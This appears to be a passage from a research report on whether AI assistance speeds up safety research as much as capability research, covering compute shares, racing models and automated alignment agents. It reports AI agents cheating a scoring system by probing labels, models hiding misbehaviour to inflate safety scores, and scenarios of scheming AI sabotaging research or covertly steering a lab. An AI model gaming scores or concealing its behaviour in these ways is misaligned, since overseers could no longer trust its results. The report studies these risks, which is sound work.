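All of this evidence is about general research or AI research as a whole. The argument that scarce compute limits safety research less also needs evidence that safety research uses less compute, and that evidence is thinner.

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research expect safety work to benefit more from cognitive labour, relative to compute, than capabilities work does. They are considering the period after a handover, when AI systems both build more capable successors and try to keep those successors trustworthy and wise. Keeping them trustworthy and wise might take hardly any extra effort, or ten times as much as building them. If Greenblatt and Stastny are right, the extra effort should become easier to supply as AI labour becomes abundant. They give no data for their expectation.

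It is easy to believe that scarce compute limits conceptual safety research less than general research. Finding a flaw in an argument for a safety plan, for example, takes no training runs, so α is close to zero for this kind of work.

Other safety work may need a lot of compute. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new way of training makes models less deceptive. It has to train one model the new way and another the old way, then compare them. If deception appears only in very capable models, both have to be large, and the company may have to repeat the test with every new generation.

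General researchers can often avoid large experiments by testing a new design on a series of small models, measuring how the loss falls as the models grow, and estimating the result at full size. Safety researchers can't count on such a trend. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and it expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as the loss falls further. A safety method that works on small models may therefore fail on the large ones that matter most. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, safety research might need near-frontier experiments while general research can manage without them.

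Suppose this makes safety research the heavier user of compute, with α at 0.8, while general research stays at 0.5. With ρ at −0.4, ten times the labour makes safety research only 1.4 times as fast and general research 2.4 times as fast. However much labour is added, the speedup for safety research stays below 1.8 times. In the 36-month example, preparation drops from 72 units to 35.

Safety researchers often don't need to train a large model, though. They can take one a company has already trained to sell and question it, test it in scenarios designed to elicit bad behavior, or train it a little further, all with a small fraction of the compute used to train it originally. Projects that change how a model learns from the beginning need far more. How much compute safety research needs therefore depends on whether people can make a finished model safe or have to build safety in from the start,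 which is disputed.

An average for the whole field could also mislead. If safety research needs both arguments and large experiments, AI may finish the arguments quickly and leave the experiments as the bottleneck. Greenblatt and Stastny's own plan involves trying many kinds of training to see which improve an AI's judgement. They also suggest that if no single AI is reliable enough, a company could have many different AIs check the same work. In the formula, this checking would count as labour, but it also requires chips.

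Budgets offer one way to compare the fields. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises the cost of its research, compute's share of its spending equals α. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest was compute, α for general research could be as high as two thirds, and ten times the labour would make that research only about 1.75 times as fast. They also ask companies to publish their spending on experimental compute in each area of research, which would help show whether α is lower for safety research.

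But a low figure for safety would be hard to interpret. If a company gives its safety team few chips, the team will spend little on compute even if it badly needs more. It will seem to need little compute when it is actually short of it, so extra AI workers would help it much less than its budget suggests.

The survey of managers would be a better test, provided companies ask the heads of safety teams and general research teams the same questions. If ρ is −0.4, doubling either the researchers or the compute should make a compute-heavy team about 38% faster. For a compute-light team, doubling the researchers should increase speed by about 71%, and doubling the compute by only 13%. If safety managers say more chips would help them most, Greenblatt and Stastny's expectation is probably wrong for the work those teams do now.

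## What do models of a shared compute budget show?

However scarce compute is, AI companies have to decide how to divide it. A chip used to test a safety method could instead help train a stronger model or answer customers' questions. A new safety-relevant capability may make safety research more productive, but how much it improves safety depends partly on how companies then divide their compute.

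In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that splits its compute among customers, safety research and capability research ("general research" in this report). Two companion papers address who should give up compute for safety and what happens when several labs race. All three cover the takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

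### A lab with three uses for its chips

The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months. A share x goes to general research, a share s goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The speed of general research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes it only twice as fast. The factor φ(F) measures how much the lab's own AI helps, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. The model multiplies the two factors, so compute doesn't cap research speed the way it would if labour couldn't replace compute.

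Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here σ is safety productivity, the amount of protection a month of safety research provides at the usual share of compute, and y(s) is how many times faster the lab learns when safety gets a larger share.

The last equation gives the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which people lose control of AI for good, if they haven't lost it already:

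λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step up in capability. Both rise as AI gets stronger. Safety knowledge shrinks both in the same proportion, and every extra 0.69 units of S halves the hazard. If H is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

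In these terms, a capability that helps safety research raises σ. Spillover raises φ and shortens the takeoff.

The most important inputs are judgments, not estimates, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, an unregulated takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which independent risk assessment with a legal cap on risk cuts to about 40%. A rival needs about a year to catch up if the leader stops. Gan derives σ from the 40% figure by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues. This treatment implies that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured the true figure.

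Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. One is that the lab, at full speed, gives 50% of its compute to general research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Another is that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a top AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Gan also cites forecasts of the risk that are much lower than 75%. One group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5% to 10%.

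### More compute or better research?

In Gan's scenario, half of the lab's usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff can learn a lot by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

The table shows what this implies at the fitted safety productivity.

| Share of compute for safety | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard |
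|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Five times the compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Doubling safety productivity doubles the speed of learning, whatever share of compute goes to safety. To double it through compute alone, the lab would have to raise safety's share from 5% to 45%. If returns to compute diminish this quickly, supporters of acceleration are right to look for better research methods as well as more chips.

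The comparison assumes that the new capability speeds up both halves of the learning. If it doubled the speed of only the half that uses compute, the other half would still build up at its old monthly rate, much like the calendar-bound work in the break-even condition. Total learning would then go 1.5 times as fast, which the lab could match with a 20% share.

### Is there enough time to learn?

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. The regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

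Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the limit. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

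At the fitted productivity, this leaves time to spare. But a less productive lab needs proportionally longer, and if its safety productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), it cannot keep both promises under any plan.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic a target, since a lab that put every chip into safety would never develop anything. Gan describes a plan that works at a productivity of 0.69. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so general research needs only 12.5% of them instead of 50%, and safety gets the rest. In the fitted scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and the plan cuts it to 8% at that productivity. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so it's hard to imagine a company choosing this plan. Nobody knows whether a workable plan exists between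 0.57 and 0.69.

If a new capability has so much spillover that the full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months instead of 18, the same 12 months of permitted delay give the lab 24 months in total. If the lab still has to cut the hazard 57-fold, the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to about 0.72. Safety productivity would therefore have to rise by about a quarter to make up for the lost time.

Safety productivity needs to rise by only a quarter when general progress speeds up by half, because spillover shortens only the takeoff here and the rival still needs a full year to catch up. If the rival learns the same method and can catch up in eight months, the lab has only 20 months, and the minimum rises to 0.86. Safety productivity must then rise by half, as much as general progress, which matches the break-even condition when there is no calendar-bound work.

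Holding the 57-fold cut fixed probably exaggerates how much the length of the takeoff matters. When Gan refitted the scenario to a 36-month takeoff, the final hazard was about 250 times a newly fitted limit. The lab had longer to learn but still faced a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so its models had to be more dangerous to begin with. The minimum productivity fell only to 0.50, compared with 0.36 under a fixed 57-fold cut.

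Gan also tests a direct kind of spillover, in which each chip used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for general research. The effect of this spillover depends on the regulation. One rule guarantees minimum shares of compute for safety and customers and leaves the rest for general research. It cuts the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points. The cut is the same with or without spillover, because the regulator can offset the spillover by leaving less compute for general research.

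A cap on monthly hazard does much worse. The cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 points without spillover, but raises it by 23.9 points with spillover. When the lab reaches the cap, it slows down and moves the freed chips to safety research. If that research also advances capability, the lab has to leave some of those chips out of it to keep capability progress slow. Spillover therefore does little harm when a regulator can hold general progress to a schedule, but can do a lot of harm otherwise.

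Gan assumes that better AI makes general research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff but doesn't make safety research any more productive. This assumption is unfavourable to supporters of acceleration. People who hope for a handover expect AI to transform safety research too. If safety productivity triples over the takeoff, the theoretical minimum drops from 0.57 to 0.22 of the initial fitted value. The plan that starts with a year of safety research benefits much less, with its requirement dropping from 0.69 to 0.64, because so much of the learning happens before the AI improves.

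Safety knowledge may also go out of date. If half of it no longer applies by the end of the takeoff, the same plan needs a productivity of 1.07, slightly more than the fitted value. A tool that produces results about today's models would then be less useful than one that produces results about models in general, even if both looked equally productive at first.

### Customers can pay too

The shared-bottleneck argument is usually about safety research and general research competing for the same chips, but customers also use a large share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from general research.

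Taking the chips from customers gives them less service for a while but doesn't change the schedule of AI development. Taking them from general research delays every later model. In Gan's main example, each percentage point of compute taken from general research delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a chip taken from general research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better AI, and for the chips that general research will free up when the takeoff ends.

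The less harmful source of chips depends on how much compute customers could eventually use. If they could use more than about 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, a delay hurts them a lot, and taking chips from them now does less harm. If they could use less, some chips should come from general research too. The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value, which Gan assumes and doesn't measure.

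If customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff, the lab can raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If they give up the same total value but mostly at the start, the chance falls to 51%. In the best plan of this kind that Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5% by the halfway point in capability.

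Early safety research does more good because its results protect every later model. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three months of the takeoff. Customers also lose less by giving up chips early, since the AI that would have run on them is less capable. If the same is true in the real world, a safety-relevant capability that arrives late in the takeoff will be worth much less than one that is ready when it begins.

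Taking chips from general research isn't always safer. It slows takeoff, which keeps each dangerous model in use for longer, and the delay is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as the fitted value, taking a chip from general research removes less hazard than taking one from customers. Gan shows that if safety research achieves nothing, a permanent cut in general research makes catastrophe more likely. This result is a problem for critics who treat any extra time as a gain, although the model leaves out laws, treaties and institutions, which are much of what they want the time for.

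Gan also considers a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the worst of 13 cases, when customers can use all the chips freed after the takeoff, the best fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge. Learning in advance whether safety research has spillover would remove this gap, because spillover changes how much customers lose under each rule, and so how much safety research the regulator can require. The gap would not shrink if the regulator learned only whether safety productivity is weak, because weak productivity barely changes which rule is best.

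### How racing uses up the gains

In the models discussed so far, a single lab follows whatever plan the regulator chooses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three labs that each choose how much compute to give general research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

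A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers total hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs agreed on one rule to maximise their combined value, they would accept the delay if it lowered total hazard by at least 0.0025. As a result, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

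Gan builds the 18-month takeoff into the model by setting the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50% of their compute on general research. The model therefore shows how much slower labs would go if they stopped competing, but not why they race this fast. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves general research only 0.06% of compute and doesn't account for foreign rivals. If the rule can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

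Now suppose every lab has to give safety 25% of its compute instead of 5%. If the labs kept general research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46% by Gan's equations. But safer AI makes speed less risky, so the labs raise general research to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1%.

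Higher safety productivity has a similar effect. This is the closest that Gan's racing model comes to testing differential acceleration without spillover.

| Safety productivity | Compute for general research when labs race | Chance of catastrophe if labs stay at 50% | Chance of catastrophe when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% |
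| 1.5 times | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% |

Labs respond by racing faster, which absorbs between 26% and 34% of the gain. About two thirds or more of the benefit remains, so competition alone doesn't defeat the case for acceleration. However, safety productivity has to rise further than it would have to if labs kept to their old speed.

Spillover makes the race worse. If labs at the usual compute shares would finish in 12 months instead of 18, and competition is equally fierce, they give general research the maximum 95% of their compute and finish in 9.4 months. Spillover directly removes six months, and the labs' response removes nearly three more. The chance of catastrophe rises to 79%. The increase looks small because Gan resets the level of danger so that a full-speed takeoff still carries a 75% risk, however short it is.

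A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one lab cuts general research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if all three labs made it.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead, Semafor reported.

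Sharing research between rival labs could slow an AI race. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving AI, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would fully share the danger its research added to. But real labs publish late and keep their best methods private, and foreign competitors would read the papers too. A safety team that publishes a powerful training method while other labs keep theirs secret can't expect this benefit.

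### When does better safety lead to more risk?

People may respond to better protection by behaving less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Gan builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which shows how the value of finishing first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe. In Gan's racing model, each lab's safety share is fixed, so a lab can respond only by changing its speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead lets racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance.

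A small example shows how much a lab can change its speed when its safety methods improve. Suppose a lab moves at speed v and faces a total hazard of v²/q, where q measures how well its safety methods work. The lab picks the speed that maximizes its gain from going fast minus the hazard. If q doubles and the lab doesn't change its speed, the hazard halves. The table gives the result when the lab does change its speed.

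| What extra speed is worth to the lab | Change in speed | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every month saved | 26% faster | 21% lower |
| The same for every doubling of speed | 41% faster | no change |
| The same for every unit of speed | 100% faster | 100% higher |

Doubling q therefore makes the world safer only if the lab speeds up by less than 41%. The lab is likely to stay below this limit if each further month saved brings a smaller reward or adds more danger than the last. If extra speed remains rewarding, the lab may exceed the limit, and better safety methods would then make a catastrophe more likely.

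The labs in Gan's racing model are most like the first row, because both what a lab loses by waiting and its odds of winning the prize depend on how many months it saves. There is also a limit to how far they can respond, since a lab can't spend more compute on general research than it has. A company with investors who will always pay for more chips would reach that limit later.

When safety research is weak, making it more productive can even slow the race. At three quarters of the fitted productivity, the labs in Gan's model give general research 95% of their compute, compared with 50% at the fitted value, because waiting would protect them too little to justify falling behind. More productive safety research would then give them a reason to wait. Whether better safety research speeds labs up or slows them down therefore depends on how productive it already is.

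All these responses assume that labs can choose their own speed. If a regulator or a chip shortage sets that speed, labs can't respond to safer methods by going faster.

### What companies have promised and spent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team responsible for this work left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

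OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the pledge covered only the capacity OpenAI had in 2023, the promised 20% would have been about 2% of its capacity by 2025, even if OpenAI had fully honoured the pledge. A pledge meant to protect safety research during a takeoff would have to specify a share of future compute.

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate, cited by Gan, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relies on staff's best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. Gan also cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the share was similar in 2026, safety received less than 4% of all the company's compute, slightly below the 5% in Gan's scenario.

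Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest covered research, model development, free users and the company's own use of its models. Gan argues that because so much compute goes to these other uses, extra safety compute should come from general research. But if free users and internal use took much of the rest, taking compute from paying customers could still sacrifice less.

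Proposed shares for safety are much higher than the share Anthropic reports. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has suggested at least 25% of compute for published safety research and 70% for customers, which would leave at most 5% for general research.

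Governments haven't required anything similar. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and doesn't set a share of compute for safety or a limit on speed. In Gan's racing model, such audits can lower the risk by improving safety research, but labs still gain just as much from going faster.

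Outsiders can't easily check whether safety's share is rising. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of labs' publications, which measures what labs publish but not how much compute they use. Some projects are also hard to classify. A company that trains a model to reason better about alignment could count the run as safety research, general research or both, and a rule that guaranteed safety a share of compute would give the company a reason to count it as safety research.

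## Do data and feedback favour general research over safety research?

A safety team with all the compute it wanted might still get less help from AI than a general research team. AI systems learn fastest from work that people have recorded in detail and that a computer can score, and general AI research probably has more of this work than safety research does.

### Why scores help so much

Suppose a company wants AI to make its training runs use less compute. An AI agent changes the code, a computer measures how much compute the new version needs to reach the same result, and the agent tries again. It can test hundreds of changes and keep the best, even if it is bad at predicting which will work. The company can also use the measurements in reinforcement learning, so that its next model predicts better.

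Now suppose the company wants to know whether a new model would seize power if it had the chance. Nobody can safely test this by giving it the chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that safety researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on the substitute shows about the real danger, and no computer can score that judgement.

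Experts could grade the AI's judgements instead. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this is fine for tasks that people judge reliably, such as writing. But where experts make systematic mistakes, training an AI on their grades teaches it to make the mistakes they don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but safety researchers might not discover one until a dangerous model is already in use.

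It is also hard to score how well evidence has been combined. Ten papers might each suggest that a model isn't scheming, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one. A reader may have no way to tell that they share the mistake.

Chan and colleagues add that a model may hide its misbehaviour, so a safety score can rise even when safety hasn't improved. They also note that there is little data on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as it does for other teams.

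The two fields differ only in degree. Safety researchers can count how often prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards succeed, and general researchers have no automatic score for deciding which line of work to spend the next year on.

### A forecast for ten areas of research

One safety researcher has tried to forecast the order in which AI will make areas of AI research ten times faster, so that one year brings as much progress as ten years would with today's tools. The forecast doesn't give dates. It covers five areas of safety research and five of general research, and rates each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means that AI can speed the area up more easily.

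The forecaster spent about a week on this, skimming papers and AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave ratings. The table shows weighted averages, with 5/8 of the weight on the forecaster's judgement and 3/8 on the three models' ratings combined.

| Safety research | Rating | General research | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
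| Control of AI that may be scheming | 5.78 | Cheaper training and use of models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (studying a model's insides) | 5.53 | Generating and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Oversight of work people can't easily check | 4.76 | Later stages of training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

General research scores 1.24 points higher than safety research. Pretraining is the exception, because it needs so much compute that three of the safety areas rank above it. The next table gives each field's average rating on each factor and the gap between them. A positive number in the last column means the factor favours general research.

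| Factor | Weight | Safety | General | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' financial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
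| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Feedback and compute nearly cancel each other out. If the forecaster had left feedback out, the averages would have been almost equal, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for general research. Raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to about 5.4, or from 29% to 47% of the total weight, would also make them equal. Someone who thinks that researchers can't do without large experiments might accept that weight, but would also have to believe that safety research needs fewer of them, which is disputed.

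The weighted average may be too favourable to safety research. Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 for not needing compute but only 1.4 for feedback, and averaging lets the high score offset much of the low one. But low compute needs don't help much if an AI can't tell good theory from bad.

The forecaster acknowledges that the numbers are rough. The result depends heavily on the weights, and the model leaves out how easily people can divide up the work and where human staff will slow it down. An advance in AI could also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

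One good objection from a reader of the forecast is that feedback in general research will get worse as AI improves. When a model can do most tasks that take a week, a hard test of the next model may take longer than a week to run. Developers will have to speed up these tests or find a quicker measure that predicts the results. Pretraining already has such a measure, the loss, and researchers who only make a model cheaper don't need to measure its abilities again. The other three general areas don't have these advantages. If their feedback became as poor as the safety average, the gap would halve to about 0.62 points.

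The same reader thought that many safety experiments could stay short. The natural test of whether a model is only pretending to be loyal would be to let it gain enough power to take over, but that would take very long and was never an option. Safety researchers have therefore always had to use substitutes, many of which are quick.

Another reader proposed an eighth factor, whether an area can use large amounts of mediocre work. Control researchers can learn from thousands of clumsy attempts by an AI to hide a back door in a program, but mediocre ideas for pretraining are worth very little, even in large numbers. The forecaster agreed that this factor helps some safety areas but didn't think it changed the conclusion.

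The sabotage ratings are also debatable, since near-human AI may not scheme. But without that factor, general research still scores higher, 6.34 to 5.40.

### Why the order matters

Whether it is a disaster for general research to speed up first depends on how much safety work people need at each stage. One argument uses the idea of a safety tax, the effort people need to make to stay safe while they make a technology more powerful.

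AI may help people do research and negotiate treaties, so the order in which its abilities arrive changes how hard the later safety problem is. Progress in most other technologies, such as solar panels, does little to change how well people can develop them further, make them safe or agree on limits.

For example, suppose a company needs one unit of safety progress for each unit of general progress, and researchers in both fields are equally productive. It can stay safe by spending half its research budget on safety. If AI makes general research ten times as productive but doesn't help safety research, the company must spend 91% of the budget on safety. If AI instead makes only safety research ten times as productive, 9% is enough. Almost any company would agree to spend 9% of its research budget on safety, but few would agree to spend 91%.

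According to this argument, the tax will be highest when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. AI about as clever as a person would struggle to take over. It couldn't easily build an independent power base, and it couldn't secretly run its own leading AI company, because that takes too many chips. It might try to steer an existing company from the inside, but it would have to stay hidden from staff who were looking for that.

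The author expects the tax to fall again by the time AI is far beyond human level. Some kinds of mind surely think in safe and useful ways, and by then researchers will have had a lot of practice building them and will have good general theories of how to supervise AI that is smarter than its supervisors.

Progress in general research and safety research can diverge most in the middle period of research automation, when AI is already strong enough to be very dangerous. Before this period, people still do the work of automating research, so no field can get very far ahead. Afterwards, AI can automate any field people choose. During the middle period, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. It could turn out to be better at safety research, but general research has better metrics, and safety research may require philosophical competence that general research does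 not.

The advantage from metrics may not last. The author suspects that an AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could use its own judgement in place of simple scores. If so, a boost to safety-relevant judgement helps most if it arrives before the middle period, and much less afterwards.

The author isn't very confident in this picture. The low tax at the beginning depends on companies watching their own systems closely, and the low tax at the end depends on old safety methods still working on new kinds of AI. But the picture doesn't need to be very precise to support the practical advice, which is to keep working on the safety of early systems, build political support for accepting a high tax later, and speed up the uses of AI that would help people through the middle period.

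### AI systems that do alignment research

AI can already do some alignment research very well if someone provides a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to use these labels to train a stronger model. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

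Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents because they could submit unlimited answers to the scoring system. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods, developed on chat, to maths and programming, one worked on both and the other only on maths. They then tried one of the best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

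In a later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more familiar safety problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. Chen and colleagues scored the agents on three to five benchmarks and threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

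The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

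However, the researchers had to submit a method without trying it out, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this work, the model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%, after far more extensive alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the score on that audit, so the gap in real behaviour may be larger than the gap in scores.

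These results show that safety work varies widely around the forecast's average. Work on a known, measurable kind of misbehaviour looks much like general research, and AI can speed it up just as readily. Chen and colleagues warn that harder problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers would then need many long runs instead of hundreds of half-hour ones, and alignment could improve more slowly than general ability. This is a reason to doubt that safety experiments will stay short.

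Having a score doesn't guarantee success either. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents do an interpretability task, finding the part of a model's internal activity that corresponds to a given idea. A computer scores how strongly and selectively the part the agent chooses responds to the idea, and whether changing it alters what the model writes. Of ten leading agents, Kimi K3 did best, closely followed by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the agents still fell well short of the expert baseline.

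### When nobody supplies the score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. It used the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about a model for data in tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, and chips for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for a major conference.

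The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original papers, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with over half their AI budget unspent.

The agents did get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Better graders may therefore help less than the forecast implies. An agent can learn from a low score that something is wrong, but in open-ended research it still has to work out what to do instead.

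Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A second run of one of the projects, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. If the paper is right, companies will find it increasingly easy to speed up work they can measure. This would help general research more than safety research if a larger share of general research is measurable, as Bowkis and colleagues believe.

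But general research also includes problems that need open-ended judgement, and it may slow down once agents have used up the measurable improvements. Better judgement would then speed up both general and safety research, as critics of acceleration fear.

### Making safety work easier to score

The obvious remedy is to give safety research the scores and data it lacks. The forecaster suggests building models with known flaws for researchers to find, running experiments that compare methods of oversight, and simulating contests between an AI that tries to do harm and a system that tries to stop it. Each turns a vague problem into one where researchers can measure their progress.

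On the forecast's numbers, if nothing else changed, the average feedback rating for safety would have to more than double to close the gap, from 3.4 to 7.7, which is slightly above the rating for general research. Giving safety research as much data as general research would shrink the gap by only 0.08 points, though this depends on the very low weight that the forecaster gave to data.

Someone also has to design the scores. Wen and colleagues think this is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, rather than having ideas or testing them. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark produced methods that didn't work elsewhere, so a developer needs several good tests for each problem, and nobody can write a test for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Bowkis and colleagues warn against leaving this design work to AI, because if an agent designs a flawed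 measure, the flaw spreads to all the research that tries to improve the score.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of getting data for the kind of judgement that has no score, one of which is to train a model on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also get better at designing new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict something else.

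Researchers can test a model's research choices on projects that finished after its training data ends, because the model can't have seen the results. They can give it the early notes and code, ask it to continue, and compare its choices with what people did and found. Failed projects are useful too, but people rarely publish them. AI agents record every failed attempt by default, and Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on these records.

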